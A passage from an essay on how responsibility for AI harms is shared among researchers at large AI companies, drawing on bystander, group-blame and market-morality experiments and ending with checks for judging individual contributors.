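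The ratings cover organizations and other broad categories, so we can't use them to judge whether a particular engineer at an AI company deserves a 5 or a 1. They also mostly measure duties to prevent future harm, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who should address a risk, who can address it, and who contributes to the harm.

People can rate a company as highly responsible without rating anyone who works there as more or less responsible. *The Group Knobe Effect* concludes that ordinary people regard groups themselves as deserving blame and praise. Someone who blames an AI company for an accident may therefore not have decided whether any of its researchers are to blame.

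### From eight students to several hundred researchers

None of these experiments compared a team of 300 with a workforce of 125,000, so they can't show that the AI researcher feels more responsible than the machinist did. In the seizure experiment, much of the effect appeared with only four other witnesses. If the presence of others is enough to make someone feel less responsible, a researcher on a team of 300 might feel as anonymous as a machinist among 125,000. Or she might think mostly about the dozen people she works with every day.

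The belief that the harm will happen anyway probably carries over to AI companies, because it doesn't depend on a particular group size. A researcher can believe that her colleagues, other applicants for her job, or rival companies would cause the harm if she didn't. The second round of the charity experiment suggests that experience can strengthen this belief. Staff who have watched several objections fail may stop objecting, even if the next one has a better chance.

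The students in the mouse experiment had no way to agree that everyone would refuse, but AI researchers can talk to one another before they decide. Employees who sign an open letter can find out how many others share their concerns, which may make each of them think acting is worthwhile. Researchers also face the same choice for years and can change their minds, while the students had minutes to decide.

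High pay is another difference. The €10 stayed the same whether people decided alone or in groups, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the reward grows. But Falk and colleagues' model of someone who cares only about consequences gives a rough idea. Such a person takes the money if

(chance that refusing prevents the harm) × (personal cost of knowing the harm happened) ≤ reward

Suppose a researcher would need $10 million to make up for her distress at a certain harm. She will take a job that pays $1 million only if she thinks her refusal has at most a 10% chance of preventing the harm, but she will take one that pays $5 million even if she thinks the chance is 50%. Large salaries could therefore lead people to accept work that they would refuse for less, even when they think their refusal could well prevent harm. Large salaries also give people a motive to underestimate their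 influence, although Falk and colleagues found little sign of such self-deception when the reward was €10.

Some people don't reason like this. Among those who were certain their choice couldn't save the mice, 17.9% still refused the money. A few may have misunderstood the experiment, but others probably thought killing was wrong whatever everyone else did.

### Checks for a judge

Someone judging a contributor, or judging themselves, can guard against the most likely errors with a few checks:

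1. **Judge the person before learning the team's size.** Write down what they did, what they knew and what they could have refused, and decide how responsible they were. If the headcount then changes the verdict, look for the fact about this person that it changed. The size of the team may reveal that five colleagues could do the same job, for example, but "there were thousands of them" is not a reason by itself.
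2. **Add up the shares.** If the shares of work, credit or compensation come to more than 100%, at least one of them is too high. Ratings of responsibility can exceed 100% without any mistake. If they come to exactly 100%, check whether the judge lowered one person's rating only to make room for another's.
3. **Keep fame apart from contribution.** Describe each person's decisions without their name or title, and ask someone who knows the work to rank them. A well-known researcher may have joined after the main decisions, while the person who chose the training data may never have given an interview.
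4. **Replace the AI system with a human colleague.** Imagine that a person with the same abilities and the same freedom to act had done the system's part of the work. If the researcher now seems less responsible, the first verdict may have rested on the mere fact that her teammate was an AI system.
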